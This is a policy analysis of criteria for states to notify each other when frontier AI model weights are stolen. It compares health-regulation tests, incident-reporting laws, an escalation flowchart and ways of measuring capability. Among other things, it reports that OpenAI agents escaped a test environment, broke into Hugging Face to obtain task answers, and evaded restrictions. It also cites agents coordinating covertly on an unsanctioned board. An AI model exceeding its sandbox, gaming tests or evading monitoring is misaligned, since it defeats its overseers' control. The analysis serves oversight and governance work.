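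States would probably exchange few notices about stolen weights too, but each unnecessary notice to a rival state would do more harm. Suppose that two states each assess 20 breaches a year and that only one of those 40 breaches matters. Edelstein's figures imply that they would exchange about 25 notices, 24 of them unnecessary. Officials could easily read that many, but the companies involved might not accept having their weaknesses described to a foreign government 24 times for one useful warning.

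### How officials use the test in practice

For *Descriptive review and evaluation of the functioning of the International Health Regulations* (2012), Anema, Druyts and colleagues asked officials about their own use of Annex 2, interviewing 29 National Focal Points and surveying 133 between October 2009 and February 2010. In the survey, 88% rated their knowledge of Annex 2 as good or excellent, 77% said they always or usually used it to assess potential emergencies, and 95% found it always or usually useful for deciding whether to notify.

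This confidence is hard to reconcile with Haustein's results from the same months, in which most respondents broke the any-two rule. Anema and colleagues acknowledge that the officials may have wanted to please WHO, which had commissioned the survey. The officials also had little practice. Of Haustein's respondents, 18% had not applied Annex 2 in the previous year and another 51% had applied it less than once a month.

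Later evaluations focus more on how officials work than on whether they reach the right decision. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) collected 121 responses in late 2019. Among officials who had notified WHO of a potential emergency, 76% had based the decision mostly or completely on the Annex 2 criteria, while 13% of all respondents had never sent a notification. Over 35% said that other ministries or agencies had to clear their notices. Officials in different countries can therefore reach the same assessment but differ in whether they notify WHO, even without deliberate under-reporting.

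WHO runs simulation exercises to give officials practice. Its regional office for Europe held one with 46 states in November 2019, and the office's *Exercise JADE 2019 Report* (2020) explains that many focal points rarely get to practise communicating about potential emergencies. Officials responsible for weight breaches would have even fewer real cases to learn from, so their states would need to run similar exercises from the start.

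### Broad criteria and precise ones

Researchers disagree about whether the wording of Annex 2 has held back reporting. According to WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*, the first evaluators mostly blamed conditions within countries, such as weak surveillance and fear of trade restrictions. Anema and colleagues suggest the wording may also be responsible. Vague criteria give a hesitant official room to decide against reporting, although people had assumed they would lead states to report too much.

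Anema and colleagues did not test whether officials use their discretion to stay silent, and Haustein's figures only partly support this idea. The officials called fewer events notifiable than their own answers required, which fits the idea. But they called more events notifiable under the Regulations than they did on personal judgment, so Annex 2 seems to have encouraged reporting a little, despite its vagueness.

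Broad wording can cover threats that nobody foresaw. Haustein and Edelstein both value this flexibility but recommend more precise criteria. Edelstein and colleagues would tighten the criteria for seriousness and unusualness, where their investigator's predictions were worst, without losing sensitivity. In Anema's survey, about half of the officials wanted numerical thresholds for particular diseases, and about two-thirds wanted more case scenarios for training.

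Thresholds make officials agree, but sometimes on the wrong answer. Suppose a rule said that a dengue outbreak is serious only if cases have doubled since the previous year. Officials everywhere would dismiss a 60% rise, even if a deadlier strain had caused it.

Case scenarios like those in WHO's guidance are probably the better compromise, because the criterion can keep a broad word such as "serious". Anema and colleagues argue that officials have less room to decide against reporting when they find a similar case marked as notifiable. States could also add new cases as technology changes without renegotiating the criterion.

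In a test for stolen weights, the word "capable" would most need such cases, because it is the closest counterpart to "serious", the criterion on which Edelstein's investigator did no better than chance.

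## How do existing AI rules and proposals decide?

Several existing rules set out when an AI company must report a serious incident to a public authority, and the main ones all mention model weights. None of them requires a state to tell another state anything, but they largely determine how much a government knows when it has to decide whether to notify another state.

### The clauses on stolen weights

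California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier models are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) quotes the clause on weights, which covers unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration, but only if the event "results in death or bodily injury". The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a law-enforcement or public-safety agency within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

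A developer that discovers the theft of its best model therefore has nothing to report under this clause until somebody is hurt, and it may never learn of the harm. If a hospital's systems fail months later in another country, the developer has no logs that would connect the failure with its model. This is one of Gomez and colleagues' main objections to triggers based on confirmed harm, because the company that discovers a theft can rarely see the damage that follows.

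Arnold and Llerena also quote a broader definition, citing the state's Labor Code. It covers the larger class of foundation models and adds damage to or loss of property. Under that wording, a regulator might argue that the theft is itself a loss of property, although the owner still has the original weights. But the duty to report concerns frontier models, and Arnold and Llerena also give "bodily injury" as the lowest harm that counts, so the narrower wording probably applies.

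New York's Senate Bill 6953-B, the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025, would have required developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the theft gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not occurred. Developers would have had 72 hours from learning of the incident, or from learning enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. The enacted law kept the 72 hours but dropped this definition, and according to Arnold and Llerena it now defines a critical safety incident exactly as California does. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

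Illinois's SB 315, which Arnold and Llerena count among the existing state laws, uses the same definition. A single definition is convenient for companies that operate in all three states, but it means all three laws miss the same thefts.

The European Union's AI Act likewise defines a serious incident mainly by its harm, such as a death, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet the Act's reporting duty, and its safety chapter covers weights more specifically. According to Gomez and colleagues, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days if they establish or suspect with "reasonable likelihood" that their model had a causal role in it. The Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act requires all developers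 of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Act's computing threshold for such models is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's.

The condition that the model played a causal role fits cases where a model copies its own weights out of the company or carries out a cyberattack. It fits ordinary theft less well, because a stolen model need not have caused anything. It would make little sense for the Code to list exfiltration but exempt most thefts, so a cautious signatory would report a theft. A signatory reluctant to report could cite the causal condition and the Act's harm-based definition.

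The broadest clause is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a draft bill dated 23 June under Representative Moran's name. It covers unauthorised access to weights, theft, some attempted thefts, "evidence that model weights have been exfiltrated or materially compromised", and a model's own attempts to get weights out without permission. The definition of weights includes other internal artifacts that are enough to make the model usable. An event would be reportable even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to report within seven days of when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that the event occurred, or sooner if there were an imminent risk of serious harm. It could send an incomplete report and supplement it later.

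The passage on attempts is garbled. It refers to weights "that the developer reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining", but leaves out who had that prospect. The missing words presumably refer to an intruder with a real chance of success, in which case companies would not have to report every failed phishing email.

The bill is only a proposal, and it contains no list of models or computing threshold. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to set "capability or other thresholds" and designate the models and developers covered, so the duty would have no practical effect until the Secretary did so.

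| Rule | Models covered | Evidence needed | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Discovery of the incident | Yes, death or bodily injury | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Frontier models | Knowledge or reasonable belief | No, but the theft must show an increased risk of critical harm | 72 hours |
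| New York, RAISE Act as enacted | Frontier models | A finding that the incident occurred | Yes, as in California | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | Reasonable likelihood that the model had a causal role | Unclear for thefts | 5 days |
| U.S. House of Representatives bill | Designated by the Secretary of Commerce | Knowledge or reasonable belief | No | 7 days |

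The health regulations give a state up to 72 hours to pass on a report after it reaches the national level. If the same limit applied to weight thefts, and the company and the state each used all their time, foreign governments would hear of a theft ten days after the developer first believed it had happened under the House bill. Under California's law, they would hear after 18 days, if the theft was reportable at all.

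### Companies that hold weights but don't develop models

These duties fall on developers, which leaves out many of the companies that store weights. The U.S. House bill would apply to anyone who develops or trains a covered model, or who modifies one so substantially that it meets the threshold. Fireworks AI, whose breach in autumn 2026 exposed incomplete weights, mainly runs models for other businesses. Unless it had modified a covered model in this way, the bill would not have required it to report the breach. Its customers might have had to report, but they would have known only what Fireworks told them.

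In Europe, general cybersecurity law may fill part of this gap. The EU's NIS2 directive applies to companies in listed sectors, including digital infrastructure, whether or not they develop AI. As Gomez and colleagues summarise it, an incident is significant if it has caused or could cause severe operational disruption or financial loss, or if it has harmed or could harm other people. The company must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. This timetable is close to the preliminary notice that a test for stolen weights would need. Because potential harm counts, a company need not wait for damage before reporting.

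NIS2 also provides for cross-border notification when an incident affects two or more member states. Of these rules, it comes closest to a duty between states, but it applies only within the EU. It's also doubtful whether a stolen model that nobody has used yet "affects" a second country.

### Passing a company's report to another government

A government that receives a report may not be free to share it with other governments. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, the Secretary of Commerce could pass reports to other US agencies, including the intelligence services, and would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours if the risk was imminent or ongoing, and within 30 days otherwise. The bill does not provide for telling foreign governments. A separate clause preserves the use of reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent" a risk to national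 security or public safety. Officials could perhaps rely on that clause to warn another state, but a treaty would need a firmer legal basis for sharing reports.

The bill would also bar anyone from using a report as evidence against the company that submitted it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself, and would bar US authorities from using it to regulate that company. These protections give companies a reason to be candid, but they would not bind a foreign government that received the same information. A company might reasonably write a vaguer report if it knew that the US government would forward the contents to the Chinese government.

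State laws add another step, because California's reports go to a state office while the federal government conducts foreign relations. Arnold and Llerena warn that a report loses most of its value if it stays in a state agency with limited authority, and they note that some state laws restrict how agencies share what they learn about companies' internal use of models. The EU has a clearer route. Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows, but doesn't require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries with which they have confidentiality agreements.

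### The break-in at Hugging Face

The state laws had their first serious test when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though the case did not involve stolen weights. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. The agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and were trying to get the answers to hacking tasks OpenAI had set them.

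According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI arguably had no legal duty to report any of this. The states' shared definition of a critical safety incident has four categories, and three of them require actual harm of a kind that did not occur. The fourth covers a frontier model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. Such behaviour counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

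It was unclear whether the agents had deceived anyone. They got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive. But they may have just been using every available means to solve the task, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote, the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Later evidence makes deception somewhat more plausible. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

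The condition about evaluations was easier to meet, since OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skills in a controlled setting and had not planned an attack on a real company. The condition about catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet. California defines such a risk as one of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so a lawyer could argue that it fell far below either threshold.

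A regulator could read the statute differently, but this argument shows how much a company gains when an event is reportable only if it meets every condition. If a lawyer thinks each of the three conditions is 70% likely to be met, and that they are independent, the chance that all three are met is about 34% (0.7³). The company could honestly conclude that the event probably meets each condition but is probably not reportable.

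Despite the gap in the law, OpenAI disclosed the event voluntarily. It remained unclear how hard the test environment had been to escape, how OpenAI had detected the breach and whether similar incidents had happened before. According to Arnold and Llerena, even a mandatory report would have had to include little more than a date and a brief summary.

The House bill would probably have covered the break-in, provided that the Secretary of Commerce had designated the models. Under the bill, either circumventing safeguards or obtaining unauthorised access to systems is enough to require a report. The bill also has conditions that must all be met, but they apply to the exemption. A developer is exempt only if the behaviour was caused solely by an evaluation designed to elicit it, the model was not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment. A company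 that is unsure about any of these conditions must report.

California's clause on weights requires a report only when exfiltration and injury both occur, and the developer can usually establish only the exfiltration. The clause on deception also requires a combination of conditions.

### Eight questions and three outcomes

The nearest thing to a decision tool for international use is a flowchart of eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues published in April 2026. They are six researchers at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, two AI policy organisations. They developed the flowchart after comparing SB 53 and the EU rules with incident systems in health, finance, aviation, nuclear safety and other fields. It has three outcomes: "escalate" means an international response is needed, "alert" means sharing information or offering support, and "discard" means no international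 action.

| Step | Question | Result of a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a causal factor? | Continue |
| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | Continue |
| 3 | Has one of three immediate triggers occurred? | Escalate |
| 4 | Is the incident part of a broader pattern? | Assess the related incidents together |
| 5 | Has harm in a recognised category reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate |
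| 6 | Does the spread of the incident require international coordination? | Escalate, or alert in milder cases |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Escalate |
| 8 | Has a near miss exposed a weakness that other systems may share? | Alert |

The process discards an incident that gets through all eight steps without a result. It also discards an incident if the assessor is confident at step 1 that AI was not involved, but if the assessor is unsure, the incident stays in the process while someone investigates. Step 4 joins an incident to an earlier one if they share a technical cause and occurred within about 30 days of each other. The limit is 60 days for similar patterns of use and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models.

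Unlike Annex 2, the flowchart has no rule about meeting two criteria, so a single "yes" at step 3, 5 or 7 is enough to escalate. The immediate triggers at step 3 work like the always-notify list that includes smallpox. They are expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the exfiltration of weights from a sufficiently dangerous model, and a developer's loss of control over an AI system.

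Gomez and colleagues consider an immediate trigger justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The theft of a highly capable model fits these conditions fairly well. The likelihood of harm is the most debatable condition, since a thief may want the weights for commercial use.

### Why intent and novelty are not criteria

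Gomez and colleagues considered whether each possible criterion was relevant to the decision, whether established systems used it, and whether officials could assess it with the information they would realistically have. They rejected intent, which Annex 2 also leaves out, because the need for a response depends on the harm rather than the motive, and because investigators can rarely establish a motive in the first days.

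Novelty was harder to decide, because unusualness is one of the criteria in Annex 2. Gomez and colleagues found novelty partly relevant but not feasible to assess. They argue that an unprecedented incident does not need an international response if it has caused no harm and could not plausibly spread, and they describe unusualness in Annex 2 as modifying severity.

That description understates its role, because under the any-two rule unusualness counts for as much as seriousness, and neither is enough alone.

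They also believe other steps capture what matters about novelty, because step 4 would identify an incident that has no precedent and step 8 would pick up new kinds of failure. In practice, step 4 does little to single out unprecedented incidents, because an incident that matches no earlier one goes on to step 5 as an individual case, just as it would if nobody had asked about patterns.

There is still a good case for leaving novelty out of a test for stolen weights. Edelstein's investigator had trouble judging what was unusual even for diseases. So few weight thefts are known that nearly every one would count as unusual, and the criterion wouldn't separate the important ones from the rest.

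Arnold and Llerena nevertheless want unexpected information to be a reason for reporting within a country. The two positions are compatible because the reports have different purposes. A domestic regulator learns from surprises, and can collect many reports if each is a small burden. Sending a notice to a rival state is a greater burden, so surprise alone is a weak reason to send one.

### Ten incidents, none of them a weight theft

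Gomez and colleagues tested the flowchart on ten incidents, mostly from a public database, and then changed some of the facts to see whether the result changed. They chose the incidents to cover different types of risk and expose difficult cases.

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State hackers' use of Claude Code for espionage; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation aimed at AI training data |
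| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly defamed a software maintainer |
| Discard | A foiled ricin plot in India; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's failure to alert police about a user before a school shooting in Canada |

The flowchart worked best on incidents that had a clear beginning, severe effects and an identifiable role for AI, and worked badly on harm that builds up gradually. For instance, the psychological harm to chatbot users did not reach level 4 in any category, because the scale measures tangible damage. The flowchart escalated this case only because the chatbots were in use around the world, a standard that would keep it escalated permanently.

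No incident in the test was a theft of weights. The closest was the exposed database, which researchers from Wiz entered in under three minutes. It held about 1.5 million access tokens and gave them control over other people's AI agents. They reported the flaw, the platform closed it within hours, and the flowchart's result was "alert". This resembles a weight breach in which an outsider had access but nobody knows of any malicious copying. However, a platform can cancel exposed tokens but not copied weights, so the result doesn't directly apply to weight theft.

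The test also cannot show how accurate or reproducible the flowchart is. The same people designed and applied it, and unlike the researchers who evaluated Annex 2, they had no independent judgment of which incidents deserved an international response. Gomez and colleagues aimed only to find out where the thresholds fail.

Their own account shows that the flowchart is hard to apply consistently. Step 2 excludes no type of AI system, yet they discarded the Israeli targeting systems because of an exclusion for military use. They noted that this was potentially the most severe of the ten incidents. They also give two explanations for the Grok deepfakes. In one passage, the images escalated at step 5 because their combined harm was severe enough. In another, the images never reached level 4 and escalated because they spread across borders. Both explanations lead to escalation, but officials in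 different countries would need to know which question decided it before they could apply the result to a new case.

### A stolen model in the flowchart

Suppose an intruder logs in with an employee's password and copies the complete weights of a leading model to a server abroad, and nobody has used the copy yet. At step 1 of the flowchart, the assessor must decide whether AI was present in the causal chain. The literal answer is a confident "no", because a person carried out the theft with an ordinary password. The flowchart then ends in "discard" before the assessor reaches the trigger for stolen weights.

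Gomez and colleagues clearly did not intend this, since they name weight theft as a main reason for immediate triggers. An assessor could avoid the problem by counting harm the model may cause later, but putting the question about weights first, or exempting it from step 1, would be safer. Including even one weight theft among the ten test incidents would probably have revealed the problem.

At step 3, the theft triggers immediate escalation if the model is one "whose unmitigated capabilities pose a significant uplift in misuse risk" and no one has confirmed containment. "Unmitigated" is a sensible word here because a thief can get around the developer's safeguards. "Containment" needs a definition. A developer that has locked the intruder out may consider the incident contained, even though the copy is still on the server abroad. If containment means that no usable copy remains outside the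 owner's control, almost no completed theft will count as contained.

Neither step 3 nor step 8 covers a failed theft. Step 3 applies only if exfiltration has occurred, and step 8, which covers near misses, excludes the types of danger listed in step 3. An intruder who was minutes away from copying a leading model would therefore not trigger an alert, even if other developers had the same flaw. The U.S. House of Representatives bill handles this better because it covers attempted theft, as well as serious incidents that were reasonably likely to happen and that only luck or someone else's action prevented.

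If the stolen model isn't dangerous enough for step 3, the remaining steps are unlikely to select the theft. Steps 5 and 7 require harm, and on the day of the theft it hasn't caused any. Step 6 is about spread, and Gomez and colleagues mention the exfiltration of weights as one way for a dangerous capability to spread. But the questions at that step are about harm that has occurred in several countries or is still spreading.

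The flowchart's result for a theft with no visible damage thus depends almost entirely on what counts as a "significant uplift in misuse risk". The flowchart has no figure or list of capabilities to define this. Gomez and colleagues deliberately left the thresholds open so that users could set them according to how much risk they accept. Two states could therefore follow the flowchart and still disagree about whether the same stolen model required a warning.

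## How capable must the stolen model be?

States could replace a phrase like "significant uplift in misuse risk" with a more definite criterion based on the amount of computing used to train the model, the danger level its developer assigned it, its results in a government institute's tests, or its lead over the best open-weight model.

### Training compute

The thresholds in European and Californian law, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, are the easiest to apply. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, so they can apply the thresholds even to a half-trained model. Two officials with the same records should almost never disagree about whether a model qualifies, but officials abroad don't have those records. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes estimates, but it labels those for GPT-5 and Grok 4 "speculative" and gives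 none for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5.

The bigger problem is that training compute poorly predicts what a model can do. The table compares some of Epoch's compute estimates with its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.

| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Index score | Over 10²⁵? | Over 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 | Yes | No |
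| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 | Yes | No |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 | No | No |

Grok 4 was trained with about 86 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5, but the two models have similar scores. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so there is no need to steal it, but a closed model trained as efficiently to the same score would also fall below both thresholds. GPT-4 is over the European threshold despite scoring 22 points lower. If the estimate for GPT-5 is right, someone who stole it on the day of its release would have taken the highest-scoring model in the table, even though it is below California's threshold.

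Lowering the thresholds would bring in efficient models, but also a great many weak ones. Compute is more useful as an early filter for deciding which models developers must test for dangerous abilities.

### The developer's own danger levels

Many leading developers already run such tests and sort their models into levels. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level, because of its cyber abilities.

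A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack on a hardened browser that ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

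Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its CB-1 threshold, meaning the model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. It judges that Opus 5.5 has not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons. Neither threshold would be very useful for distinguishing between Anthropic's models in a notification test, because CB-1 also covers Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, and not even Claude Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-2.

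Officials in two countries who look up the level a company has published for a model will record the same answer, but only because the company has already made the judgment. It is much less certain that another company would have judged the model the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve companies' policies and found that thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable conditions attached. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

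### Converting one company's levels into another's

Companies also define their levels differently. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects many of the definitions as they stood in December 2025. Anthropic has since rewritten its own. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 now requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. A rough conversion table for chemical and biological weapons would look like this:

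| What the model makes possible | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with basic technical training makes a known weapon | High | CB-1 | High |
| Someone with little skill makes a known weapon | High | CB-1 | Critical |
| An expert develops a highly dangerous new weapon | Critical | CB-2, if the model can replace world-leading specialists | Critical |

If a treaty covered every "Critical" model, states would have to report the theft of a model that fits the middle row if Microsoft had built it, but not if OpenAI had. The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack. As other models improve, Meta's answer could change from yes to no while OpenAI's stayed the same.

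Cyber abilities are harder to convert from one company's scale to another's. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and its sibling Fable 5.1 as having the strongest cyber abilities of any model it has released. That ranks them against Anthropic's other models, but officials can't use it to tell whether either one would reach OpenAI's Critical level.

Even a good conversion table would need regular updates, because companies can change their definitions without asking any government. Anthropic reworded its threshold for AI research in April 2026 and described the change as a clarification, as it did when it revised CB-2. States could refer to a dated version of each policy, but developers would stop testing against the old wording. A conversion table would be even less useful between the United States and China, since none of the twelve companies on METR's list is Chinese. States that want a common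 threshold will probably have to write their own definitions and agree on tests for them.

### Tests by a government institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, with five attempts at each. The other is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

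AISI used both on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On the short tasks, it performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. If a treaty set its threshold at six months behind the frontier, GLM-5.2 would meet it on the short tasks but not in the simulated attack, even though the same institute ran both tests. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

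CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also assessed GLM-5.2. It concluded that the model probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at its release but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. The two institutes broadly agree, but neither finding directly establishes whether the model would meet a reporting threshold. To decide that, states would have to set the tasks, number of attempts, computing budget and pass mark in advance.

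Tests also become obsolete. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into Astra's training data and built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. AISI's simulated networks can also mislead because they have no active defenders, so a model that does well on them might fail against a well-guarded company. AISI's results may slightly understate the open models' abilities, though, because AISI made no special effort to get their best performance.

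A government also can't start testing after a theft if it has only 48 hours to assess the event. The institute needs to have tested the model already, which means the developer must have given it access. Foreign officials can repeat the test only on the public version, which may hide much of what a thief would have.

### Why officials should ignore the safeguards

When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, it also judged the model's safeguards good enough for release. The two judgments are compatible because the second is about people who use Astra through OpenAI. When tested with requests for prohibited cyber assistance that were designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An official who tried the public version might therefore conclude that Astra is fairly harmless.

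A thief would escape most of Astra's safeguards, and a model's refusals may already be weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused AISI's short tasks, and the testers got around this by asking again.

Anthropic drew the same distinction for Mythos 5 in June 2026. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A notification test should therefore measure what skilled people could do with the weights after removing the model's refusals and adding good tools.

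The drawback is that few people outside the company can observe the answer, so developers would have to record it before a theft. OpenAI already does something close to this. Its published cyber results for Astra reflect the wider access it gives defenders, not the default version. Wider access may still leave some safeguards in place, so even these results could understate the capability a thief would get.

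### The lead over open-weight models

A warning about a stolen model is less useful if anyone can download one that is just as good. This makes the model's lead over open-weight models an attractive criterion, and unlike the other measures, it reflects what the theft adds to existing dangers. Anyone can test the open models, and outsiders can at least test the public version of a closed model that its developer has released.

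In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or eight points on its index, since January. An earlier Epoch AI comparison put the lag at three months and about seven points. Using a different index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months before it. These estimates are fairly consistent, at three to four months.

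A single model's lead is harder to establish. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158 and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released three days earlier, a score of 152. But their uncertainty ranges, 155 to 166 and 148 to 159 respectively, overlap. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether an open model had caught up.

### How quickly the lead disappears

Epoch has separately estimated that frontier models improve by about 14 to 15 index points a year. At that pace, four months of progress is about five points, less than the eight Epoch measured. The calculation assumes steady progress, but scores jump with each major release, so the measured gap is the better guide to the size of the lead.

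If open models also gain 14 to 15 points a year, they need six to seven months to make up eight points. A stolen frontier model would then keep its general lead for about four months based on the measured lag, or six to seven based on this calculation. If a company took four months to discover the theft, about three of the eight points would be left by this calculation, but by the measured lag an open model would already have caught up.

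A state may still need to report a theft after an open model overtakes the stolen one on average, because the stolen model can keep a lasting lead in one dangerous skill. Other countries must prepare for the open model anyway, but that may not prepare them for what the stolen model can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stolen model scores 60 in each of ten skills, while an open model scores 64 in nine of them and 30 in designing pathogens. The open model has the higher average, 60.6, but the stolen model scores twice as high in designing pathogens, the skill that worries other governments most.

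There is some evidence of such a difference in cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cyber lag at six to seven months in October 2026, compared with the four months Epoch found on its general index in May. The measurements are five months apart, so part of the difference may come from changes in the models. If the difference is real, a stolen model could keep its advantage in cyberattacks for two or three months after open models had caught up on average. The lag could also grow. AISI warns that its results can't be used to predict whether open models will reproduce the unusually large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The results also can't be used to estimate the lag in biology.

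Officials should therefore compare models skill by skill, and treat a theft as adding little only if an open model matches the stolen one in every skill on an agreed list. They also need a fixed date for the comparison, preferably the day the thief could first have obtained the weights. If they used the day of the decision, a company's seven-month delay in reporting a theft could remove the duty, because open models might have caught up by then. Using the earlier date, states would sometimes receive a notice about a model that anyone can now download, but they might still want to know that the thief had a head start.

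This criterion makes a state's reporting duties depend on what companies in other countries publish. If the leading Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, American models would stay ahead of open-weight models for longer and more thefts would become notifiable, even though the stolen models would be no more dangerous. Nor is a stolen model safe just because an open-weight model matches it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Stealing a closed model with the same skill would add little to that danger.

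### Listed models and secret ones

With a published list of covered models, officials could look up a name instead of making most of these judgments, and companies would know beforehand which thefts they had to report. But Anthropic alone released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September 2026 and Haiku 5.5 in October. If states had to approve each addition jointly, the list would always be behind new releases.

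A public list also can't include a model whose existence is secret, and such a model may be the most capable one a company has. A general criterion can cover secret models if it applies to any model "whether or not released". It should also allow for unfinished tests. In August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, and it did not confirm that it had until September. If someone had stolen the weights in between, OpenAI could not yet have said whether the model was Critical. Officials should therefore count a model as covered unless its developer can rule that level out.

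The notice need not name the model. It could say that somebody may have stolen a model able to attack well-protected systems without human help. A government might be very reluctant to reveal that such a model exists, even without naming it. But a rival could not prepare for the threat without knowing roughly that much.

States could combine the two approaches, with a short public list of models that always count and a general criterion for the rest. For unreleased models, each government could keep a confidential register in which developers enter a model's code name and latest test results once its training passes a compute threshold. Officials could then check the register within the 48 hours instead of arguing about capability after the theft. The public list would also need a rule for removing a model once open-weight models match it in every dangerous skill, because otherwise most of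 the list would soon be models that thieves have little reason to steal.

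## How certain must the theft be?

Before any theft, a developer can record what a model can do, but it may take weeks to establish whether someone has stolen it, and sometimes nobody ever finds out. The notification test must therefore specify how much evidence is enough, and officials need a common way to describe the evidence they have.

### Four grades of evidence

A workable scale would have four grades, each with a test that an official can check against a record.

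| Grade | Observable test | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby intrusion | Someone unauthorised controlled an account or machine that could open the weight files without a further break-in | Login records; a forensic report on the machine |
| Access | Someone unauthorised opened at least one weight file | File access logs |
| Transfer | Data left the place that held the weights, in an amount and at a time that fit the files, and the company can't account for it | Records of network traffic or of an external drive |
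| Outside copy | Someone examined a copy outside the owner's control and matched it to the original | Recovered files; identifying marks in them |

The test for a nearby intrusion is deliberately narrow because nearly every large company has intruders somewhere in its network at some point. An intruder who has reached only the marketing department's email, for example, is not near the weights.

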